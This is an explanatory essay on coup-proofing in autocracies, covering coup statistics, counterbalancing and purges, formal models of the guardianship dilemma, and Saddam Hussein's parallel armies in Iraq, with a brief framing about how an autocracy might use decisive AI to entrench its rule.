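# Coup-proofing, regime security and how autocracies would use decisive AI

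## Why autocrats fear their own armed forces

Soldiers who can protect an autocrat from rebels and foreign armies can also remove him. Rulers therefore practise coup-proofing, which means making a coup harder to organise or less likely to succeed. A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting ruler. Kings, generals and party leaders have all used similar methods. They split their forces, rotate officers between posts, create a second army alongside the first, give sensitive commands to relatives and pay informers.

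The definition of a coup follows Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. It excludes civil wars, because rebels come from outside the state, and plots that the police break up before anyone moves, because nothing overt has happened. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, also distinguishes coups from assassinations, because coup plotters want the leader's office, while an assassin may want only his death. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days.

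Niger's military government faced a mutiny in August 2026. It had taken power in a 2023 coup, when General Abdourahamane Tiani, commander of the presidential guard, detained the elected president he was supposed to protect. On the night of 28 August 2026, aggrieved soldiers fought loyal units and their Russian allies in the capital, Niamey, according to *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026). The rebels tried to enter the presidential palace. This time the presidential guard pushed them back, according to a security source quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026). National television went off air for just over an hour.

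### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik compiled a record of the dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two thirds of them lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of that group, or about 45% of all the dictators in the record.

Other counts also show that coups are a major cause of autocrats' exits, though the shares vary. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, which compares leaders who seized office with leaders who illegally extended their stay, cites a database in which coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 65.8%. It also cites a study by Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein in which coups account for about a third of all exits in autocracies, more than any other kind of exit, including regular handovers. That is lower than the 45% derived from Svolik, probably because the studies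 differ in which exits they count. Together, these figures suggest that coups have ended between a third and a half of autocrats' tenures. The share is far smaller among leaders of every kind. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reports 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Open attempts succeeded slightly more often than they failed. The Center uses broader criteria than Powell and Thyne, so the two sets of totals are not directly comparable. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group of leaders.

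Ruler security is one person's safety in office, while regime security is the survival of the ruling group and its institutions, whoever leads them. A regime can survive its ruler's fall largely intact, as when a junta replaces its chairman with another general from the same circle. The two kinds of security can also conflict. A ruler who purges his ablest colleagues makes himself harder to replace, but may leave the ruling group with nobody fit to succeed him.

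### A coup as a problem of coordination

A few dozen people can carry out a coup because most of the state takes no part in it. Edward Luttwak, whose 1969 handbook on coups is Quinlivan's starting point, described plotters who capture a small, vital part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They have to seize power quickly and then quickly gain everyone else's acceptance.

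Whether other officers accept a coup depends on what they expect each other to do. A colonel who commands a tank battalion near the capital may know nothing of the plot until he hears shooting at four in the morning. He faces prison or execution if he joins a coup that fails, and much the same if he resists one that succeeds. His opinion of the ruler may therefore matter less to him than his guess about what the other battalion commanders will do, and they are making the same guess about him. So plotters try to look as if they have won before they actually have. They try to seize the television station as well as the palace because a broadcast reaches every commander at once, and each of them knows that the others have heard it too.

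Recruiting for a coup is difficult. McMahon and Slantchev note that members of a plot have reasons to back out. Preparations must also stay secret, and the plotters need to win over or neutralise units that know nothing of the plan. The chance of keeping a plot secret falls quickly as it grows. Suppose each officer approached has a 5% chance of reporting the plotters. After ten approaches, the chance that the plot is still secret is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If closer surveillance raises the chance of a report to 15%, that figure drops to about 20%. In this example, surveillance would defeat most plots of that size without making officers any more content.

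### What each measure does to a plot

Sudduth's review *Coup-proofing and civil war* (2016) separates measures that reduce officers' ability to organise a coup from payments that reduce their desire to, and calls only the former "coup-proofing". Quinlivan's broader list of coup-proofing measures includes payments and, a little surprisingly, encouraging technical expertise in the regular army.

Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing in which a ruler uses armed forces outside the regular army's command to check that army. Rulers often divide the regular forces as well. A general who commands one of four forces around the capital cannot count on seizing the city alone. He has to either recruit the commanders of the rival forces, who may report him, or plan to fight them. Some rulers also limit joint training and communication between branches, so that officers in different services hardly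 know one another.

The most demanding form of counterbalancing is a parallel military, an armed force with its own command, recruits and weapons that can fight the regular army. According to Quinlivan, it must be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to engage disloyal units near important places, above all the capital, but it need not match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. Quinlivan adds that it should answer to the ruler outside the defence ministry and that it needs equipment like the army's, because army officers would disregard a lightly armed militia.

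Saudi Arabia has the oldest parallel military in the Middle East. The Saudi National Guard grew out of the tribal forces of Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, and when Quinlivan wrote it still recruited from tribes that had stood by him in a 1929 revolt. The regular army drew heavily on the Hejaz, a region Ibn Saud had conquered. Planners in the 1970s sent the army to new military cities near the borders and placed the Guard's main garrisons between the army and Riyadh, to block a march on the capital. By the late 1990s the Guard had eight brigades to the army's nine. Ground troops are of little use against aircraft, so the rulers restricted the fuel for the air force's training flights, which limited their range.

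Rotation weakens the personal ties through which officers recruit one another. A commander who moves every year or two has little time to learn which subordinates would follow him in a coup. Purges go further by removing suspected rivals. Once a ruler has removed enough of them and put followers in the key posts, the remaining critics are too weak to act.

Some autocrats fill sensitive posts with people from their own family, tribe or sect, a group Quinlivan calls a "community of trust". Its members owe their position to the ruler and may well lose it if he falls, so a plotter takes a serious risk in approaching one of them. But the group may be small. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which the Assad family belongs, made up about 12% of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age had served, the community would have supplied 13.7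 security men per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000, and Northern Ireland during its internal conflict had as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000. A committed minority can therefore guard a capital and police a fairly quiet country, but it cannot also fill a large field army, so a ruler who expects a big war has to arm people from outside the group.

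Informers make it riskier for a plotter to approach anyone, as in the arithmetic above. Rulers usually keep several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and each other and report to the ruler separately, because a single agency could hide a plot or join one. All of this counts as internal security spending, which covers police, secret police, paramilitaries, surveillance and censorship, but not defence against other states.

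Spending more on the armed forces can lower or raise the risk of a coup. Contented officers have less reason to rebel. In Niger, by contrast, Cascais and Barry (2026), in *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military*, describe soldiers who fight jihadist groups at great personal risk, with poor equipment and little pay. But Sudduth reviews arguments that richer armies are better able to carry out a coup, and that officers who expect cuts may strike first to prevent them. They may even strike because they wrongly believe that the ruler has broken a promise. It matters a great deal whether the money goes to salaries and pensions, which do not help soldiers seize power, or to weapons, which do. McMahon and Slantchev rightly object that studies of total military budgets mix the two, and so cannot show whether comfort or firepower changes the risk.

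How well the other measures prevent coups is also in dispute, and the statistical evidence is mixed.

### The guardianship dilemma

All of these measures must deal with what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Machiavelli warned that able hired captains have ambitions of their own and that incompetent ones lose wars. When modern rulers choose officers, this dilemma becomes the loyalty-competence trade-off, because able officers could succeed in a plot and loyal ones may fail at their job.

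McMahon and Slantchev put the dilemma into a small formal model and concluded that the usual version is wrong. Their model has a ruler, a general and an outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion. Let *s* stand for the strength of the general's force, that is, his competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him, and set the strength of the ruler's own defences at 1. A coup then succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). Whoever commands the force afterwards still has to meet the outside threat, of size *T*, and beats it with probability s/(s + T). A general who stays loyal and survives enjoys a benefit *b*, which depends on how well his social group does under the existing order. A general who takes over and survives enjoys the full prize, 1. Defeat is worth 0, and launching a coup costs *c*. The general stays loyal if

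b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

which rearranges to

T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

Under this condition, a big enough outside threat keeps the general loyal. Suppose b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, values McMahon and Slantchev use in their plots, and the general's force is four times as strong as the ruler's defences. Against a threat of size 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 to him and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. Against a threat of size 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. The larger threat deters him because a successful plotter inherits the war. After Mali's officers overthrew their president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, the state still had the rebellion to fight.

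In McMahon and Slantchev's model, no coups happen if the ruler and the general both know the size of the threat. The ruler chooses the ablest general from the most privileged group and, if a full-strength army would tempt the general to stage a coup, cuts its resources until he is better off staying loyal. The army may then be too weak for the enemy outside. Coups happen only when the general knows how serious the threat is and the ruler has to guess. If the ruler guesses that it is small, he provides a small army, which stays loyal but cannot cope if he is wrong. If he guesses that it is large, he provides a bigger one, which the general uses against the government if the threat turns out to be slight. The risk of a coup in the model therefore comes from disagreement about the threat, which should be widest after a long peace and narrowest in a war. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies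 that find fewer coups in countries at war or in an international crisis, though both studies explain the pattern in other ways.

The model also implies that rulers should not deliberately choose mediocre officers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2011 that a ruler may prefer a less able deputy, because an able one can see when the enemy is weak and betrayal is safe. McMahon and Slantchev answer that ability costs the ruler nothing while weapons cost money, so it is cheaper to appoint the best general and give him fewer weapons. This is persuasive only if the ruler can control the supply of weapons precisely, and rulers tend to lose that control in wars. A larger gap is that the model includes only one general, who has nobody to coordinate with, so it explains little about the measures that keep officers apart. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that they did not set out to explain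 how officers organise coups.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects instead that the earlier model lets a general only rebel or fight for the ruler, when a real general can also do nothing and let a popular uprising or a rebel army remove the ruler. Paine considers this inaction the main reason to fear a competent army. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact because the new government needs soldiers too, and officers who expect to keep their careers have little motive to save the old ruler. Tunisia's army did not fight for President Ben Ali in January 2011, and it outlived his regime.

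McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general would lose everything if outsiders overthrew the ruler, so a serious threat makes him loyal. Paine disagrees, arguing that the general may lose nothing. On Paine's account, a ruler can depend on a competent army only against radical movements that would destroy the whole ruling elite, including the officers, and has good reason to put competence first only when facing such a movement.

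Suppose a ruler can keep either a weak army or a strong one. The strong army would be better at stopping outsiders but more dangerous to the ruler.

| Army | Yearly risk from outsiders | Yearly risk of a coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, original danger | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| Strong, original danger | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Weak, outside danger halved | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Strong, outside danger halved | 1.5% | 7% | 8.5% |

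(Adding the risks slightly overstates the totals, since a ruler can fall only once, but it does not change which army is safer.) At first the ruler is safer with the strong army. When the outside danger halves, he is safer with the weak one, and the switch happens once the danger has fallen by about 44%. A ruler who weakens his own army in a quiet decade may therefore be judging his own survival correctly, even if the country is worse off.

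Both theories imply that the ruler would choose the weak army sooner than in the table. The table keeps the strong army's coup risk at 7%, but McMahon and Slantchev would expect it to rise as the outside threat recedes. Paine would question the strong army's 3% risk from outsiders, since a competent army might stand aside. If the true risk from outsiders is 8%, the strong army's total risk is 15% and the weak army is safer from the start.

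Al Jazeera's *Niger Coup* predicts that Niger's government will respond to the August mutiny with purges, a stronger presidential guard and tighter control of the capital, Niamey. Troops kept in Niamey can't fight at the front, where jihadist groups could gain ground, and further defeats could anger the army enough to cause another coup.

Rulers have had to live with this dilemma because they depend on armed people who can change sides. Decisive AI, meaning AI so far ahead of all rivals' that its holder could overcome any opposition at home or abroad, might end that dependence. A common forecast is that an autocracy that gained decisive AI would first use it to make its rule permanent. That would be a case of lock-in, an arrangement of power or values so durable that later people cannot realistically change it. The forecast can be tested against the record of how autocrats have used the means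 they already had.

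## What studies across countries find about divided forces and purges

Researchers have tested coup-proofing by recording, year by year, which armed forces each state kept, which officers the ruler dismissed and whether anyone attempted a coup. Their results on rival forces conflict, partly because they count those forces differently. Their results on purges are more consistent and, somewhat surprisingly, show that rulers tend to purge officers when the danger of a coup is low.

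### Do rival forces prevent coups?

A presidential guard might protect a ruler by discouraging officers from attempting a coup or by defeating them if they try. The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested these effects separately in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018). She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army, but found no sign that soldiers attempted fewer of them. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, covers 110 countries over fifty years. The data on who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force come from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, as she explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021).

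De Bruin also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed, to learn how rival forces defeat a coup. A rival force might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since the commanders of separate forces rarely meet, or its members might fight back because they expect a new military government to demote or disband them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that resistance was much more common than coordination problems as the reason. A rival force therefore seems to help mainly after a coup has begun. This may be why it does not discourage attempts, since plotters can still organise within the army and hope that the rival force will stand aside.

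This result is odd if plotters judge their chances well. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, counts 245 successes in 491 attempts. It argues that such a high success rate for such a rare event means that plotters act only when they expect to win. If so, a strong guard would deter most of them, and the few who went ahead would win about as often as plotters elsewhere. De Bruin instead found no fewer attempts and more failures. Plotters may underestimate how hard the guard will fight, or they may resent it enough to accept worse odds.

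Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) found no significant link between the number of ground forces and coup attempts or their success. But it also found that states with any paramilitary forces had fewer attempts and fewer successes. Jin's *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (2024) compares these results to show how much the findings depend on the measure.

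A common measure comes from Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, an article which argues that coup-proofing makes armies fight worse. It gives an "effective number" of ground forces:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each *s* is one force's share of all the troops. A single army scores 1 and two equal forces score 2. An army with three quarters of the troops, beside a guard with the other quarter, scores 1.6. An army of 100,000 beside a guard of 5,000 scores only 1.1, barely more than an undivided army. Yet a parallel military, as Quinlivan noted, need not match the army in size, so the index may miss exactly the guards that matter most.

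In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) argued that dividing the forces has a U-shaped effect. In their data for 1975 to 1999, coup attempts became less likely as a state approached two equally strong forces, and more likely again beyond that point. A straight line fitted to a U can be nearly flat, which may be why Powell's test of the number of forces found no effect. Böhmelt and Pilster expected coup success to follow the same curve, but the data did not support this.

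| Study | Measure | Effect on coup attempts | Effect on their success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Effective number of ground forces | None found | None found |
| Powell | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance between rival forces | Fewest near two equal forces | None found |
| De Bruin | Security forces outside military command | No reduction found | Less likely |

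De Bruin's evidence on whether coups succeed seems the most persuasive, because the case studies show soldiers in rival forces fighting the plotters. It is still unclear whether rival forces ever deter an attempt. Gassebner and colleagues (2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million versions of a statistical model, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out as causes. Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, wrote that this research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

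Even a ruler who lowers his yearly risk of a coup may only postpone his fall. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer and rulers lasted longer, but that the risk of falling to a coup over those longer reigns stayed high. For example, a ruler who faces a 6% risk every year for ten years has about a 46% chance of losing power to a coup. If he cuts the yearly risk to 2% but faces it for thirty years, the chance is still about 45%.

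### Democracies divide their forces too

India's home ministry commands several large armed police forces that are separate from the army, including the Central Reserve Police Force and the Border Security Force. India has never had a coup, but this is weak evidence that the police forces prevented one, because soldiers seldom attempt coups against elected governments. In a study that pools democracies with autocracies, divided forces could easily appear to explain an absence of coups that is due to elections.

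The number of forces also doesn't show why a government created them. India's armed police patrol borders and fight insurgents, so they would have work to do even if the government had never feared the army. Former French colonies have more rival forces than most countries, partly because they inherited paramilitary police from France. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, concedes that the index of ground forces includes units not designed for coup-proofing, though most of them play some part in it.

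Elected leaders can fear soldiers as well. Powell's dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), describes how the United States cut the Continental Army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon afterwards to 80 privates, even though Britain, France and Spain held territory nearby. The remaining soldiers guarded military stores under officers no more senior than captain. The Americans weakened the army instead of balancing it with rival forces, but they faced the same guardianship dilemma as an autocrat.

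### Civil war and repression

Some autocrats hold the capital for decades while rebels control parts of the countryside. Powell's 2017 article attributes this to rulers' reluctance to send their best troops away. A coup-proofed state often has a weak regular army and a strong guard. A ruler who feels safe from a coup can send the guard to crush a rebellion early, but one who fears a coup keeps it near the palace, which gives would-be rebels a better chance.

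Iraq in 2014 fits this explanation, even though Nuri al-Maliki was an elected prime minister. Maliki had enlarged a special operations force from about 4,500 men to 10,000 and brought it under his direct control. That June, up to 30,000 Iraqi soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. By August, rumours of a coup were circulating, and Maliki posted elite troops throughout Baghdad.

Powell tested the idea on 107 autocracies from 1971 to 2011, counting civil conflicts that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year and excluding events that were really coups. The median autocracy scored 1.6 on the index of ground forces. For a country that scored 3, the predicted chance of a new conflict in a given year was 1.5% when the ruler had little reason to fear a coup. It rose to 2.7% when the estimated risk of a coup attempt was 10%, and to 5.8% when that risk was 20%.

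Those figures show what happens to a heavily divided state as its coup risk rises. Isolating the effect of the division itself requires comparing states with the same coup risk. At a risk of 10%, Powell's coefficients imply that a country scoring 3 has about 2.6 times the odds of a new conflict compared with a country with a single army. At zero risk, the estimated odds are lower for the divided country, but the difference is not statistically significant.

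The result is less secure than it looks. Powell used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, the result is still significant at the 5% level in the simplest model, but narrowly falls short in the versions that allow for lasting differences between countries. The estimates of coup risk also depend partly on wealth and growth, so high-risk states may be prone to rebellion for other reasons. Powell reduces this problem by controlling for income and several other causes of war, but cannot rule it out.

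Purges seem to have mixed effects on rebellion. Powell cites a 2011 study by Philip Roessler, which found that rulers who expelled an ethnic group from government reduced the danger of a coup by that group but made an insurgency more likely. The expelled politicians and officers took their money, contacts and followers with them. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue, however, that purging senior officers can deter unrest, because it shows that the regime can find and remove powerful opponents. The two arguments are compatible, since a dismissed general may have no base for a rebellion, while an ethnic group that loses its share of power may have a home region and people willing to fight.

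Rival forces can also turn a coup attempt into a civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war but are more likely to where an armed counterweight exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and another attempt in 1965 that became a civil war. The danger is hard to separate from the protection, because a guard that defeats coups by fighting may also keep fighting when neither side can win quickly.

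In *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Chestnut Greitens compared Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines and found that fragmented, socially exclusive security agencies were more violent and worse informed. Rivalry gives agencies a reason to withhold information from one another. Officers from a narrow social group also have few contacts among the people they watch, so they struggle to identify the ruler's actual opponents and hurt many other people instead. De Bruin cites the book as evidence that coup-proofing gives security forces incentives to repress civilians.

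Evidence from a few countries cannot establish a general rule, and a frightened ruler might be violent whatever kind of police he had. The argument about information is still convincing, and it leaves the ruler with a hard choice. A single, broadly recruited agency would know more about the population, but its chief would be better placed to overthrow him.

### When rulers dare to act

Creating a rival force can provoke the coup that the ruler fears. De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created one. According to The Strategy Bridge, the risk rose after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The case studies fit this pattern only loosely. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and kept power. Modibo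 Keïta created a militia in Mali and lost power in a coup, but Kwame Nkrumah, who had created a presidential guard in Ghana, also lost power in a coup.

De Bruin acknowledges that the data cannot show whether the new force caused the coup attempt. A ruler who already expects trouble is more likely both to create a new force and to face a coup attempt, even if the force does nothing to provoke it.

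Purges can also provoke coups. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. In Uganda, Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and lost power to him in 1971. Many scholars nevertheless assumed that rulers purge most when they are most afraid of a coup. Others, including Svolik, suggested that rulers gather power secretly, but purges are often public. Kim Jong-un, for example, dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting.

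Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, offers another explanation, which is that rulers purge when officers are too weak for the moment to respond. The argument rests on a model with two periods. Let *p₁* be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and *p₂* the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left the officers alone. A purge of size *c* lowers the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). It does so only after a delay, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while. Let *π* be what a successful coup is worth to the officers. If they strike now, they can expect p₁π. If they wait, the ruler later has to buy them off with what a coup would then be worth, p₂π/(1 + c). They therefore put up with the purge as long as

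c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of success now and would have a 40% chance next year. The ruler can purge up to c = 1, which cuts next year's chance to 20%. The officers then gain nothing by striking early, so they wait, and the ruler has kept the danger from growing. He will purge only if he loses no more than π(p₂ − p₁) by doing so, which is 0.16 if π is 0.8. If instead a coup has a 40% chance now and a 20% chance next year, the officers do best to strike at once, whatever the ruler does, and a purge only adds to his losses.

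To test this, Sudduth needed moments when officers were temporarily weak. One such moment comes just after a successful coup, which shows everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler. Doubters hesitate to challenge him until that information is out of date. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a 1969 coup and then dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted his own coup, but other officers refused to join and loyal forces defeated him.

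Sudduth's data cover 438 leaders in 111 autocracies from 1969 to 2003. They purged military rivals in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Compared with other leaders, those who had taken power in a coup were significantly less likely to lose it to another coup during roughly their first three years, and significantly more likely to purge during roughly their first six. Leaders who had come to power by other means were most at risk of a coup at the start of their rule, when they purged least. Sudduth did not count the punishment of officers who had resisted the coup, and the pattern holds even when purges of officers close to the previous government are excluded, so it is not simply revenge on the losing side.

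Sudduth then compared each ruler's estimated coup risk with the usual level in his country. Purges, especially of the most senior officers, were more likely when the risk was below that level. The article reports an odds ratio of 0.0001, which describes an impossible rise in coup risk from 0 to 100%. For a drop of one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%, it implies that the odds of a purge of top officers rise by about 10%, which is a modest effect. The comparison partly repeats the test on new rulers, because the estimate of coup risk depends on how a ruler came to power and how long ago.

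The older view could still be partly right. A country with frequent coups may have more purges overall than one with few, even if rulers in both purge in their safer years. New rulers may also face few coups because they purge early, which would reverse cause and effect. Sudduth assumes that purges take time to weaken the officers. This is plausible for dismissals but less so for mass executions, which Sudduth notes are rare.

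A failed coup creates a similar opening. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in countries that experienced an event with changes over the same period in countries that did not. It found that autocrats increased counterbalancing after failed coups, an effect Kyzym calls moderate but statistically significant. Kyzym illustrates the argument with Sierra Leone and Turkey.

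Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, found that failed coups also lead to wider seizures of power. They measured how far rulers personally controlled appointments, the party and the security forces in dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, and found that this control rose sharply after failed coups. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi had governed since 1969 through a council of twelve officers, and by 1974 he had given up his administrative duties. In 1975, some council members and several army officers attempted a coup. Gaddafi cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977 and began to fill sensitive army posts with men from his own tribe. After another attempt in 1980, he built up several overlapping paramilitary forces, one of them under his son.

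A failed coup frightens the ruler, but it also identifies his enemies and makes the remaining officers doubt that a new attempt would work. Timoneda and colleagues tested whether other violent shocks also lead rulers to concentrate power, using failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars. Neither led to a similar concentration of power, so a general sense of danger does not seem to be enough to produce it. The test cannot fully separate the ruler's motive from his opportunity, because a failed coup also gives him a specific reason to fear the people around him.

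These findings make the danger of creating a new force harder to estimate. Gassebner and colleagues found that earlier coups make further ones more likely. A failed coup may therefore lead a ruler to create a guard and other officers to try again, even if the guard did not provoke them. De Bruin's result would then overstate the danger. But if rulers create new forces mainly when officers are too weak to respond, the result understates the danger to a ruler who does so in an ordinary year. It is hard to say which error is larger.

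Survivorship also biases the evidence. De Bruin points out that many earlier studies looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there. Sudduth's data include rulers who fell, but each ruler contributes one observation per year in power, so a ruler who lasted thirty years contributes thirty. The evidence on long-serving rulers therefore comes only from those who were skilful or lucky enough to last.

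Scholars disagree about what counts as a purge. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* notes that some count only cases in which the victims go to prison or die, while others, including Sudduth, also count dismissals and demotions. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may lump purges together with routine reshuffles. Goldring, in *Purges*, finds that besides removing rivals, dictators purge to punish disloyalty and to give an angry public someone to blame. Still, Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge*, find that dictators are more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation, who have their own connections and can bargain from a strong position, as one would expect if rulers often purge to remove rivals.

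The finding on timing holds up against the most common objection to this research, that frightened rulers adopt coup-proofing and then suffer the coups they feared. If fear alone drove purges, they would cluster in the most dangerous years, but Sudduth finds more of them in the safer ones. Rulers may distrust their officers all the time, but they tend to purge them when the officers cannot retaliate. This matters for what a ruler might do with AI that made him permanently safe from his officers.

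## Iraq under Saddam Hussein: parallel armies and the demands of war

Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979 to 2003, had earlier run the security apparatus of the Baath Party, a secular Arab nationalist movement. The party had good reason to fear soldiers. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, counts seven coups in Iraq between 1936 and 1941, and officers overthrew the monarchy in 1958. Baathists took part in a successful coup in February 1963 and lost power in another that November. They returned in July 1968 with the help of three discontented officers, whom they pushed aside within two weeks. Saddam forced one ruling general at gunpoint to leave for a new post as ambassador to Morocco. Another general later recalled Saddam saying that the army was "like a pet tiger".

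### Guards around guards

The Baathists purged the officer corps, filled the vacancies with party members and then built up other forces alongside the army. In 1970 Saddam oversaw the creation of the Popular Army, a party militia that answered to him rather than to the defence ministry. It had 250,000 men by 1980, more than the regular army's 200,000, but party officials led it and recruits trained for only about two months, mostly with small arms.

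The Republican Guard was a more serious counterweight. It was a small force in the capital when the Baathists took over, and Saddam restaffed it with party members and men from his home town, Tikrit. According to Quinlivan, it was still only one large brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, but that was enough to fight for Baghdad. Saddam later added the Special Republican Guard, which protected the leadership from all other forces, including the Republican Guard, and reportedly helped hide banned weapons from United Nations inspectors.

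By the 1990s these forces formed rings around the capital, with the least trusted furthest out, according to the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). This US military study by the Joint Center for Operational Analysis draws on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi leaders.

| Force | Main recruits | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular army | Men from all communities | Borders and invasion routes | Fight foreign armies and rebels |
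| Republican Guard | At first Tikritis and Baathists, later able men of many backgrounds | Closer to Baghdad | Stop an army revolt or a popular uprising |
| Special Republican Guard | The most reliable guardsmen | Baghdad | Stop everyone else, including the Republican Guard |

Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was too small to fill these forces. It made up about 0.1% of Iraqis, or about 17,000 people in 1988, of whom roughly 2,400 would have been men aged 20 to 39. A single division needs about 10,000 ordinary soldiers. The tribe could supply commanders and bodyguards, but a bigger Guard had to take outsiders, and by 1982 it was recruiting from other tribes, notably the Jubbur. Even Sunni Arabs, the community that dominated the regime, were only about a fifth of the mostly Shiite population.

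In June 1973 the party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly carried out a coup. He had little political support and had organised the plot badly, but no rival agency existed to catch him. The party learned that it also had to monitor its own security services, and the regime afterwards created more agencies and kept reshuffling them. One of them, the Military Security Service, had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. By one rough estimate, a fifth of Iraq's active labour force worked in the army, the police or intelligence in 1980.

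The agencies' violence helped keep them loyal, because their members could expect no mercy from a new government. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

### Four controls on the army

All the rulers Talmadge studied interfered in their armies. Talmadge argues that how they interfered matters more than how much, and examines their policies on promotions, training, command and information. A ruler who wants an army to win foreign wars promotes officers on merit, has them train often and realistically, lets field commanders make decisions and encourages units to share information. A ruler who mainly fears a coup promotes loyal officers, restricts training, divides command while keeping the decisions for himself, and stops officers from talking to one another. Talmadge calls these "best" and "worst" practices, with mixtures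 in between. The labels refer only to fighting power, since the "worst" practices may suit a ruler who fears a coup.

Iraq in 1980 was close to a pure case of the worst practices. Saddam promoted lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions without the usual commands in between. In a recorded conversation that year, a division commander frankly told Saddam that a capable officer had missed promotion only because he was not a party member. Saddam eventually allowed the promotion.

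Iraq bought modern Soviet weapons but sent few officers abroad to learn how to use them, because Saddam feared they would bring back communist ideas. He also rotated officers often. Officers at each level passed decisions upwards until the whole war depended on a few people in Baghdad. Intelligence officers eavesdropped on corps commanders, and commanders hid their losses because they feared execution. Senior officers later said they often learned about events at the front from the news media before they heard from their own commanders.

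These restrictions bear on a dispute over whether coup-proofed regimes encourage technical expertise among their officers. Quinlivan argues that they do, because a skilled officer understands how many units a coup would need and risks exposure when he tries to recruit them all. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, replies that such regimes limit expertise because it makes officers more dangerous.

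The Iraqi military's competence seems to have varied by skill. Its engineers moved an armoured division across the Karun River in the dark, and its supply system worked well. However, tank crews shot badly, and the army and air force barely cooperated. Talmadge suggests that Saddam had less to fear from officers who could build bridges than from those who could manoeuvre tanks or coordinate air strikes. This is a reasonable inference, though bridge-building may also have been easier to teach.

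### Defeat, and what Saddam changed

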